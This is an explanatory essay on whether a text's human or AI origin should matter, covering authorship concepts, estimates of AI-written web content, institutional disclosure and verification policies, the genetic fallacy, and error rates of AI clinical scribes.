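# Should It Matter Who Wrote a Text Once AI Writing Is Common and Often Legitimate?

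## What it means to ask who wrote a text

Large language models are AI systems that produce text in response to instructions. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used them to draft reports, letters, essays, medical notes and legal filings, and many employers, publishers and universities allow this with conditions. An institution that receives such a text can try to find out whether a person wrote it or check whether its content is sound. People disagree about which is worth the effort, partly because they mean different things by "wrote".

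Suppose a hospital hires a consultant to find out why patients wait so long for scans. She spends two weeks watching the department, then talks through her findings for half an hour into her phone. A model turns the recording into a ten-page report with headings and a summary. She reads it, changes two paragraphs and signs it. Did she write it? The hospital manager might feel cheated on learning how the report was made, or might not care. Which reaction is reasonable depends on what the manager wanted an author for.

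### Five questions in one

A single name on the cover used to settle several questions together. In the consultant's case they have different answers:

- Who chose the words? Mostly the model.
- Who had the ideas? The consultant, so long as the model added nothing of its own.
- Whose word is it? Hers. When the manager reads that one scanner stands idle every night, the manager believes it partly because she was there and vouches for it. Philosophers call a statement of this kind, offered on the speaker's own word, testimony.
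- Whose ability does it show? Hers at spotting a bottleneck. It is poor evidence of how well she writes.
- Who answers for it? She does. If the idle scanner turns out to have been under repair that fortnight, she has to explain the mistake, correct it and perhaps return some of her fee. This duty is answerability.

Arguments about AI writing often go wrong because the two sides are answering different questions on this list. In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* ran an op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller. Pangram, a commercial AI text detector (software that estimates from the text alone whether AI wrote it), flagged the piece as 100% AI-generated, and Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI." In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the newspaper's defence. Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's opinion pages, said the test for an op-ed was whether it carried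 the writer's own "original argument", and that this one was beyond doubt Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion".

An original argument and a genuine opinion are separate defences. The first depends on who had the ideas, and Gigot produced no drafts or chat logs to show that they were Druckenmiller's. The second depends on who vouches for the opinion, and it needs no logs, because someone can sincerely hold a view that a machine or another person suggested first.

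In a similar case in Denmark, the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, concluded that because the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg had used AI on his autobiography, he had not written it himself. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, objected that an author is the person who can answer for a text, however much of the work a machine did. Stampe was talking about who did the writing and Bjerre about who is responsible for it, so both could be right. But Bjerre's definition would suit the consultant's report better than a memoir, which many readers buy for the voice.

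Scientific publishers mostly agree that an author must be able to answer for the work. They follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for journals, which holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) applies the same test to systems that can carry out research on their own. In Pennock's view, even a system that supplies much of the thinking as well as the wording does not qualify as an author, because nobody can hold it morally responsible.

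That rule bars listing the model as an author but doesn't settle who should be listed. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, discusses the paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a geometry question that an OpenAI model had resolved. The paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author. When the blog named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the result belonged to the whole company.

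### Ideas and prose

Of the five questions, the two about words and ideas are the ones researchers have tried to measure. Rajendhran and colleagues define a document's ideas as what its author decided to say (the claims, the events, the order they come in) and its prose as the words used to say it. They take the split from a model of writing that the researchers Linda Flower and John Hayes published in 1981, in which a writer plans and then translates the plan into sentences. Since either part can come from a person or from an AI, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, sort texts into four cases. The examples here are everyday ones:

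- Human ideas, human prose: a resident writes to the council about a blocked drain.
- Human ideas, AI prose: the consultant's report, or a job applicant's letter after a chatbot has polished the grammar.
- AI ideas, human prose: a best man asks a chatbot what a wedding speech should cover, closes the window and writes the speech himself.
- AI ideas, AI prose: a shopkeeper types "write a blog post about spring gardening" and pastes the result onto the shop's website.

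The two mixed cases behave differently from the pure ones. Rajendhran and colleagues had 17 computer science graduate students and faculty write 50 short stories from outlines of AI-generated stories, without showing them the originals. Pangram, a detector that relies on wording, flagged 8% of the stories as AI, while a detector the team had trained on outlines flagged 68%. The team also had models write from increasingly detailed human plans. The outline detector flagged 95% of the texts when the model had received only a topic and 7% when it had received a full outline. The rate fell most when the prompts began to include content as well as structure. So the model supplies nearly all the ideas when it works from the shopkeeper's one-line request, but few when it works from the consultant's half hour of findings.

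The boundaries between the four cases are not firm. Desai and colleagues count any human text that a model has edited, however lightly, as AI prose. In their lightest set of edits, the model changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram's makers apply a threshold, so they don't count lightly edited text as AI prose. The job applicant's letter could therefore be AI prose by one definition and human by the other.

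An AI helping with wording can also add ideas. The editor of *Scientific American* dictated the magazine's March 2026 letter to readers, had an AI arrange it, and then asked in print, "Did I write this?" According to Scientific American's *The ghost in the machine* (2026), the AI "created no new ideas out of whole cloth". But the editor also admits in the letter that, after the first draft, the AI offered to add a data point about its own growth in science, and the editor agreed. The letter's only statistics, on how many researchers use AI, came from that offer. The editor noticed the addition and disclosed it, but a consultant skimming ten pages at the end of a long day might miss an extra finding and vouch for something she never observed.

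### Borrowed words before AI

People have long separated who words a text from who is responsible for it. Ted Sorensen wrote speeches for John F. Kennedy, and historians still wonder whom to credit for "ask not what your country can do for you". Ray Price worked on the speech in which Richard Nixon resigned the presidency, but the resignation was Nixon's. Celebrities hire ghostwriters for their memoirs. Newspaper editors rewrite a reporter's opening paragraphs without changing the byline. Translators choose every word of the foreign edition, but readers hold the original author responsible for the argument and the translator only for the translation. Business letters once carried the line "dictated but not read", which meant that the sender took responsibility for the message but not for the typing.

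*Scientific American*'s editor draws on this history in asking whether readers would have minded if an intern had drafted the letter from the same instructions. The editor supposes that some might have called it lazy but few would have taken offence. The comparison is fair as far as wording goes, but an intern can also explain what the instructions were, object to a claim that looks false, and lose the job over an invented one. If a model drafts the letter, the person who signs it has to explain the instructions, question doubtful claims and answer for invented ones.

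People have accepted ghostwriting when they wanted a speaker's commitment to the words, but not when the words were supposed to be evidence of the ability of the person presenting them. Few people thought less of Kennedy for employing Sorensen as a speechwriter, but a student who paid Sorensen to write a term paper would have been cheating, because a term paper is meant to show what the student can do.

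### How much text AI now writes

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web taken by the non-profit archive Common Crawl between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the pages through an openly available version of the AI detector Pangram, and 10% of the July 2026 pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing.

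Many of those pages predate ChatGPT, which lowers the figure. Among pages published after its release, the share was 35%, but Pew Research Center cautions in its methodology that only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random subset. It also warns against treating the result for any single page as definitive.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) covers 5.1 million pages in all languages from January 2019 to August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. For English pages alone, the estimate was 32.8%, more than three times Pew's figure from a month earlier.

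Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Pew reports the raw share of pages flagged by one detector at a strict setting, which flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues ran the same software at a looser setting, which wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, and added a second detector for pages containing English. They corrected statistically for human pages flagged by mistake and AI pages missed, and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, on which detectors do badly. For longer pages, the higher estimate is likely nearer the truth, since a raw count at a strict setting is bound to miss many AI pages. The higher estimate is weakest in its correction for missed AI pages, which relies on test collections where much of the machine text comes from 2023-era models.

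Both teams found far less AI text on government and university sites than on commercial ones. Visokay and colleagues put the share at around 6% of .gov and .edu pages and 29.5% of .com pages. They also found that the overall share has risen faster since January 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 over the two years before. They cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, about 9% of which had detectable AI use.

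Neither web study covers what people write behind a login, including much of social media. Both leave out the documents that institutions worry about most, such as admissions essays, court filings, and the clinical notes that AI scribes draft from recorded consultations. A page that a model wrote from scratch also counts the same in these totals as one that a person drafted, had a model tidy, and then checked line by line.

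### Four policies

Institutions have responded in four main ways, and often combine them.

Authorship screening means accepting, rejecting or penalising a text according to whether a human wrote it. Literary prizes have come close to it this year. In May critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and *Granta*, which had published the story, asked the AI model Claude whether they were right. Desai and colleagues report that the author was cleared of misconduct before winning. In October the Caine Prize for African Writing began reviewing its winner days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a detector flagged nearly all of the story. The author denies using AI, and the prize had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote up the case.

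Content verification means checking the claims, sources, reasoning or proof, regardless of who produced them. The hospital manager who goes to the scanning department at two in the morning to see whether a machine is idle is verifying content, and does not need to know about the dictation. A manager who screened for authorship would reject the report without checking its finding.

In a disclosure, the person who submits or publishes a text states whether and how they used AI. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, complains that "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript" is often true but gives the reader almost no information, since it could describe a spelling check or a borrowed argument. Many journals already describe people's contributions more precisely, using a standard list of roles that separates conceptualization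 from writing the first draft. Some AI rules are becoming more specific too. Guidance from the engineering society IEEE requires authors to identify the system, the sections affected and the level of use.

The remaining policy is to require a named person who answers for the text. GMU CARE's *Essential or Familiar?* (2026), a policy brief from George Mason University, recommends making a named human accountable for the accuracy of every published claim, whatever tool produced the draft. Its example is a summer reading list that two American newspapers printed in May 2025. AI had generated the titles and plot summaries, and ten of the fifteen books did not exist. The list came from a syndication partner, and nobody in either newsroom checked it.

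Brazil's national research council combined several of these in a single policy in March 2026. Its researchers must declare which AI tool they used and for what purpose, may not present generated content as human writing, and remain fully responsible for any errors the tool introduces. Visokay and colleagues similarly state in their own paper that they used AI tools to write software, find literature and edit the manuscript for readability, and that they take full responsibility for the result. Their study counts any text that a language model has revised as AI-generated, a definition that includes their own paper.

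## The argument for judging the text and not its origin

An institution that has checked a text claim by claim may see no reason to ask who wrote it. The case for dropping the question has three premises:

1. The institution wants texts that are true and useful.
2. Once someone has checked the content, a text's origin adds no information about whether it is true and useful.
3. The institution can check the content at a bearable cost.

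If all three hold, the institution should check the content and ignore the origin.

These arguments hold for the consultant's finding about the idle scanner, which the manager can check by walking down the corridor at night. Other texts are harder to judge this way, because institutions sometimes want more from them than truth and cannot always check their claims directly.

### Principles and mechanisms

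The best recent statement of the argument is the August 2026 policy brief in which GMU CARE asks policymakers to separate principles from mechanisms, which rules tend to mix. A principle is what an institution wants to protect, such as accountability, transparency or rigour. A mechanism is a practice it adopted to protect the principle, such as a byline, a reporter's notebook or a peer-review form. The requirement that a human write every word is a mechanism. It worked as a stand-in for accountability when only people wrote documents, because an editor with doubts could go back to the writer.

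The brief similarly distinguishes a text's value (whether the reasoning is sound and the evidence real) from its provenance (who or what produced its words and ideas). An honestly sourced report keeps its value even if a model drafted the prose, and "a fluent, confident document is not trustworthy because a human typed it".

GMU CARE would have institutions put three questions to any proposed rule:

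- What principle does the rule protect, in one word?
- Does the thing people are anxious about threaten that principle, or only the mechanism that has served it?
- Does the rule keep a human accountable, or does it only ban a tool?

Suppose a town council wants to ban AI-drafted public notices after one gave the wrong date for a road closure. The principle at stake is rigour, which here means getting the date right. AI drafting doesn't threaten that if someone checks the date against the roadworks schedule, which should have been happening for human-drafted notices too. The ban doesn't assign anyone to check, so the council would do better to drop it and give one officer that job.

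The questions work less well for a school that makes pupils write their essays in class without a chatbot. The principle at stake is learning, and a chatbot threatens it because a teacher can't judge a pupil from an essay a chatbot wrote. But the rule only bans a tool, so it fails the third question even though the school is right to have it. GMU CARE itself recommends in-class work for schools. The third question suits rules meant to protect accountability, whereas this one protects learning.

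GMU CARE also does not tell institutions to ignore origin; it recommends disclosure so that readers can decide how far to trust a text. Someone who has already checked the text has little need for disclosure, but most people who read a newspaper or a council notice never check it, and premise 2 does not apply to them.

*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes a form of scientific peer review in which nobody grades the prose. Researchers would submit a 1,500-word brief that makes the case for their idea, with an appendix of any length for the procedures, data and analyses. AI models would recompute the statistics, rerun the code and produce a checklist. Human reviewers would read the brief beside the checklist and judge whether the research is worth pursuing. Kostakos discloses that a language model drafted parts of the proposal and adds that readers should not care. Readers can follow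 that advice here because the proposal cites no sources and reports no data, which leaves only its reasoning to judge. Judging a paper that reports an experiment would depend much more on the models that check the appendix, and Kostakos leaves open who would audit those models.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. In an example from LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, a senator gives reasons for a proposal and someone dismisses them because she got the idea from a dream. A dream would be a bad reason to pass a law, but she is not offering it as one. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) describes the traditional diagnosis, which is that people commit the fallacy when they treat how someone arrived at a belief (its context of discovery) as if it were the grounds for holding it (its context of justification). Hans Reichenbach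 made this distinction in 1938.

Source labels can sway readers in a claim's favour as well as against it. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 American adults news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy such as a hasty generalisation. Participants read that the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, except for a control group, which saw no label. Every comment actually came from a human with AI assistance. On a five-point scale of how logical they seemed, the fallacious comments averaged 3.35 under the human label, 2.53 under the AI label and 2.40 with no label. The label made no difference to the ratings of sound comments.

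A human byline made readers more forgiving of bad reasoning, even though they needed no outside knowledge to spot it. Readers also spent about three minutes less on the task when the label credited a human, with or without AI assistance. Those who saw no label were the hardest to fool, which is a reason to hide a text's origin from whoever checks it. But the participants were paid a few dollars to judge strangers' comments, and an expert reviewing work in her own field might be harder to sway.

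The origin of a claim can still be fair evidence for it. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, describes two such cases. In one, the fact itself helped cause the belief, as when someone believes the cat is on the mat because she saw it there. In the other, the belief came from a process that is usually right, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight.

Origin is harder to use as evidence against a claim. An unreliable process still gets some things right, and Klement points out that a magic eight-ball answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time. Learning that someone relied on an eight-ball removes a reason to believe the answer but doesn't show that it is false. The origin would show that the answer is probably false only if the process were wrong more often than right, which Klement thinks is rare.

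Cases where a text's origin gives good reason to think a claim is false may be less rare when the question has more than two possible answers. If a model invents a book title for a real novelist, the book almost certainly doesn't exist, because there are far more possible titles than real ones. An editor who knew that a model had written the 2025 newspaper reading list from memory, and that nobody had checked it, would have had good reason to think many of the titles were false, as most of them were.

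The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) that a belief's origin is irrelevant only if the belief has independent justification. Nazi Germany passed the first public smoking ban, and the tobacco industry later used this to argue against bans elsewhere, but the evidence that smoking causes cancer does not depend on Nazi politics. It also does not matter whether a student was drunk when they learned that there is no largest prime number, as long as the proof is available.

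Boudry contrasts these with the Ouija board, on which a cup slides from letter to letter and seems to spell out messages from the dead. Scientists found that the people touching the cup move it themselves, through tiny muscle movements they are unaware of. This doesn't strictly rule out ghosts, but the messages were the only evidence for them, so the explanation leaves almost no reason to believe in them.

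### Origin before and after a check

Premise 2 says that a check does for any text what the proof does for the prime numbers. Probability gives an exact way to put this:

P(true | text, checks, origin) = P(true | text, checks)

The upright bar means "given". The left side is the probability that a text is true for someone who has read it, has seen the results of the checks and knows who or what wrote it. The right side leaves out the author. If the two sides are equal, knowing who or what wrote the text would not change anyone's estimate.

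Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the idea in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on Read the Sequences. In his example, a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should estimate a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should estimate 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Statisticians say that the sprinkler screens off the night.

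Yudkowsky compares a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. Before either gives an argument, the geologist deserves far more belief. If both then give equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, the geologist has at best a slight advantage. Some advantage remains because an expert is more likely to know of evidence against the claim, which nobody can discover by checking only the evidence the speaker presents.

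A text's author can become irrelevant in the same way. Suppose a guidebook publisher has 2,000 museum listings, each giving opening hours. Staff who visited the museums wrote 1,000 of them, and 950 are right. A model drafted the other 1,000, and 800 are right. The publisher considers three checks that all pass every correct listing but differ in how many wrong ones they pass.

| Check | Chance that a staff listing is right if it passes | Chance that a model listing is right if it passes |
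|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Skim an old brochure, which misses half the errors | 97.4% | 88.9% |
| Look at the museum's website, which misses one error in ten | 99.5% | 97.6% |
| Phone the museum, which misses none | 100% | 100% |

Before any check, a staff listing is 15 percentage points more likely to be right than one from the model. After the phone call, origin makes no difference, and premise 2 is exactly true. For checks in between, it is only roughly true. The odds that a listing is right start at 19 to 1 for staff and 4 to 1 for the model. The website check multiplies both by ten, to 190 to 1 and 40 to 1. The ratio between the odds stays the same, but the gap in probability shrinks to about two percentage points. Many publishers would ignore that gap in a museum listing, but a pharmacist might not ignore it in a dosage.

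Labeling a text only "human" or "AI" may also miss the part of its history that matters. In *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, Las Vergnas (2026) imagines two researchers who get identical wording from a model. One accepted the model's argument without examining it. The other developed and tested the same argument in a long exchange, then asked the model to write it up. An editor who knew this history would have more reason to trust the second researcher's text before any outside check, but an "AI" label would fit both.

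Weak checks cause another problem, because the same result can mean different things depending on who wrote the text. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They estimated from the abstracts which authors had used a language model. Among papers from 2023 onwards, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference if the paper showed no signs of AI help, and a lower chance if it did. The review scores of 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern.

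An editor who looks only at the writing therefore needs to know its origin to interpret it. But publication is an imperfect measure of quality. Some reviewers may have recognised machine-sounding prose and marked it down, so part of the pattern may reflect judgement by origin. The data also ends before much stronger models arrived.

The amount a human contributed to a text seems to be a better guide to what the text draws on than to its quality. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) compares peer reviews at four levels of human contribution, from none to all, and reports no reliable link between the human share and general quality. This is weak evidence that origin doesn't matter, since the AI judges used in the comparison agreed poorly with one another on correctness. The reviews differed more clearly in their sources, with knowledge from outside the paper under review supplying 28.0% of the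 human insights and 2.7% of the AI ones. An editor can check a complaint about a table by looking at the table, but has to investigate or take the reviewer's word when the claim is that another laboratory tried the method and gave up.

### A number and a set of war stories

In a discussion of AI-written posts on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter proposed two imaginary posts that test the argument well. The first contains a 2,000-digit number that anyone can easily verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture. The second collects first-person accounts of human rights abuses from interviews with Vietnam War veterans in nursing homes. The commenter thought that the first would keep its value if it turned out to be AI output, while the second would lose all of its value, even if no reader could tell from the text.

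The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. ProofAtlas, a website for machine-checked mathematics, lists the conjecture as open. Suppose someone posts a number that leads into a loop that never reaches 1. Anyone could run the rule on a computer until a number repeats, so the author's identity would have no bearing on whether the counterexample works.

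Something close to this happened in July 2026 with the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns formulas that move points in space using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The conjecture was that if such a formula never folds or crushes space around any point, which mathematicians test with a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, another formula of the same kind can undo it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a three-dimensional counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable. It passes the determinant test but sends three different points to the same place, so nothing can undo it.

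Readers can do part of the check by hand. The third coordinate of the formula's output, 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*, is 0 at the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), and the other two coordinates are also the same at all three points. The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

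Mathematicians did not need to know how the model had found the answer. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the details of Alpöge's prompting were still not public that week. Authors' reputations had also been a poor guide to whether their proofs of the Jacobian conjecture were correct. Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, both famous mathematicians, had each claimed to prove it, and others found subtle errors in their arguments.

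Many proofs are hard to check by hand, so mathematicians increasingly write them in a form that a program can verify. Leonardo de Moura created Lean, the most popular of these programs. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), he says that mathematicians love working with people they have never met. They can because the program checks each contribution, whoever sends it.

The veterans' accounts are different. If a man describes how his unit burned a village, a historian can confirm that the unit existed, that it was in the province at the time and that the village burned. But a model trained on the published histories could get all of that right too. The account adds to the histories what this man saw and did, and the historian's checks don't cover that. Given the same text and the same successful checks, the account is much more likely to be true if it came from a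 veteran than if a model made it up, so premise 2 fails.

Klement's first kind of fair evidence explains why. The events helped cause the account if the man was there, but not if a model invented it. The second case is like the Ouija board, where the messages were the only evidence. Discovering that a model invented the account would return the probability to where the histories had left it before anyone read the post. It would not show that the village was spared, or that nobody did what the account describes.

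A more thorough historian could visit the nursing home or listen to the interview tapes, but these checks would settle the matter only by establishing where the text came from. They might also be expensive, and they would be impossible if the men had died and nobody had kept the tapes. Premise 3 would then fail as well.

The memories in the accounts need a human source, but the wording may not. If the interviewer recorded the men and had a model tidy the grammar, most of the value would remain, so long as the model added nothing. The commenter had met a milder version of the problem in a real post that its author had drafted and Claude had rewritten. The post contained first-person remarks, including one about spending time unsupervised online as a teenager, and the commenter picked out two as the kind of thing a model should not make up. The author then published the original draft, which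 had both remarks word for word, and the commenter accepted them as honest.

### What each premise would need

Premise 1 holds only if the institution wants nothing from the text that depends on who it comes from. One way to test this is to ask whether the same words from an unknown sender would serve as well. They would for a museum's opening hours, but not for a school essay or a job reference, nor for the many texts in which readers want a person's word, as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025).

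Premise 2 needs a check that covers every claim the institution will rely on, including those that are hard to look up. The check must also miss so few errors that the author's usual accuracy hardly affects the result. A phone call to the museum is such a check, but a historian's search for a unit's location fails both conditions.

Premise 3 holds only if checking texts costs less than the texts are worth, even when people can produce them faster than anyone can read them. If an institution can check only some of the texts it receives, their origin again helps it decide which to check first. A guidebook publisher with time for 1,000 phone calls should call about the model's listings, where it would catch 200 errors, rather than the staff's, where it would catch 50.

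## Clinical notes drafted by AI

A hospital that buys an AI scribe can tell without a detector which notes a model drafted, because it chose the tool and wants clinicians to use it. The scribe records a consultation and drafts the note, and the clinician reviews and signs it. Few people object to this, since patients gain nothing from watching a doctor type. But the drafts contain mistakes, some dangerous, and the hospital relies mainly on the clinician to catch them before signing.

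### From conversation to signed note

AI tools draft clinical notes in stages, each working from the output of the one before, so an early mistake can end up in the finished record. Kuhn (2026) explains this in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how the tools work.

An AI scribe drafts the clinical note from a conversation recorded on the GP's phone. If a patient points to where his chest hurts and nobody names the spot aloud, the scribe has no information about it, or about anything else the GP sees or thinks but doesn't say. At OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, a draft appears 15 to 60 seconds after the recording uploads. Meijer and de Jong (2026), cardiologists there, write in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that the hospital deletes the audio after a week. After that, nobody can check the note against the recording.

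Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text by estimating which words fit it best. Drug names are prone to error. In Amsterdam, software transcribed pantoprazole, which reduces stomach acid, as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and turned the blood-pressure drug nebivolol into a line meaning "patient reports no fun". A clinician will probably notice those mistakes, but others look normal. In *For the record*, a review of the technology for dentists, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) describe a system that changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. They also report that the software often drops or misrecognises "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", so if the man answers "uh-uh" when the GP asks about fever, his answer may be missing from the transcript.

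The software transcribes some patients less accurately than others. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026) cites a 2020 study in which five commercial systems averaged 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved since then, but Kuhn cites more recent work that found the same kind of gap in home-care visits.

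The software also has to work out who said what. If it gets this wrong, the note can be false even when every word in the transcript is right. The GP may ask, "Any blood when you cough?", and the note records that the patient coughs up blood. Or a patient's wife may mention her asthma, and the note lists it as his. When Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes for *One note in three*, one scribe attributed the maternal grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother.

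A language model then writes the note, usually with sections for the history, the examination, the assessment and the plan. It has to leave out much of the conversation, and it can omit something important. Kuhn also warns of overstated certainty and of reversals, in which the note lists a symptom the patient denied, such as a fever. Fox and colleagues found several notes that recorded things clinicians had only discussed as if they had been done. One clinician offered a choice of two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed. Another proposed a thumb splint but immediately chose a wrist brace instead, and two of the products recorded the splint as applied. Two products also recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations.

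A good transcript does not guarantee a good note. For *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) played recordings of four simulated visits to six AI scribes. Some wrote excellent notes from slightly faulty transcripts, while others wrote weaker notes from more accurate ones. None was consistently free of errors.

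The clinician then edits the draft and signs it. Clinicians edit the assessment and plan most heavily, according to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. These sections record what the doctor thinks is wrong and what should happen next, and an AI scribe can summarise only the reasoning the doctor spoke aloud. The main risk at this stage is that the clinician will miss an error in the draft.

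### What scribes save

About 30% of US physician practices used AI scribes by September 2025, according to Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) in *Beyond human ears*. The share was lower in Britain, where Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 GPs in August 2025 for *Ambient AI in primary care*. They found that 14% were using a scribe and another 39% intended to. Doctors who have a scribe don't always use it. In one American emergency department that Wolfe and Welsh describe, doctors used theirs in 11.2% of eligible cases, and a tenth of the users accounted for 70.5% of those cases.

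The main evidence on whether AI drafting saves time comes from two randomised trials. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival tool called Nabla, or their usual way of working. Over two months, time spent on notes fell 9.5% more with Nabla than in the control group. The change with DAX did not differ significantly from the control group's. Physicians used the tools in only about a third of visits, which probably reduced the measured effect. Scores for burnout and workload improved modestly with both tools.

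The time saved per note is small in absolute terms. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note fell by 41 seconds for the Nabla group, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, and by 18 seconds for physicians who had no scribe. Without that comparison group, all 41 seconds would have appeared to come from the tool.

Many studies in this field are not randomised. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, reviewed 23 studies, of which 11 compared clinicians before and after using the tools and 12 had a non-randomised control group. They pooled 14 of these and found that workload and burnout fell by 0.71 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a moderate effect. The results varied widely, and the reviewers rated the quality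 of the evidence as generally low. Their estimate supports the claim that scribes help, but it does not reliably show how much.

The other randomised trial, by Afshar and colleagues, found a larger reduction in documentation time than the one at UCLA. Wolfe and Welsh report that its 66 practitioners began using a scribe called Abridge at staggered times over 24 weeks and spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less per day on documentation. Work exhaustion also fell. In a non-randomised study at five American academic institutions, Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with others who did not and found a similar result. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* puts the reduction at 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments.

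Rebecca Mishuris, a health information officer who worked on that study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that savings of this size are "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". Doctors may value the tool for other reasons. Meijer and de Jong immediately noticed more eye contact with patients, and one GP in the British survey liked being able to "concentrate on the patient rather than the keyboard".

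### How often the drafts are wrong

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). They scored the harm each type of error might do if left uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

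| Type of error | Drafts with the error | Drafts where the harm score was 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: the draft leaves out something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination: the draft contains something nobody said | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion: the draft misreports or misattributes something people did say | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias: the wording or selection might lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

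About two-thirds of the drafts raised no concern, but 19 drafts, or 5.3%, contained at least one error with a score of 4 or 5. One included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan, and another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. If the same rate held for the whole pilot, about 400 drafts would have had an error this serious. Omissions were the most common fault, but hallucinations were more often potentially serious: about one in five, compared with one in nine omissions.

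The physicians were volunteers who judged drafts of their own consultations, typically about four hours after the visit, without systematically checking the drafts against a recording. They could report only the errors they noticed, so the true error rates may be higher, especially for omissions.

Blease and colleagues surveyed 141 GPs who used AI scribes, and 44% found errors in 10 to 30% of their notes. While 41% corrected nearly all of their notes, 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. About half called the errors insignificant or minor, and 14% called them significant to critical. Even so, 55% rated the notes as better than standard documentation. The GPs reported the most trouble when several people were in the room (38%), when the patient had a complex history (35%) and when the patient's first language was not English (31%).

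The audit by Fox and colleagues did compare notes with transcripts. The three scribes produced 565 notes from recorded visits, some with actors as patients, and from scenarios the team wrote. An AI model searched each note for possible errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each error that the first model had rated important enough to check, and a third broke ties. By this test, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. A physician on the team checked a sample without knowing the verdicts and upheld 20 of 21.

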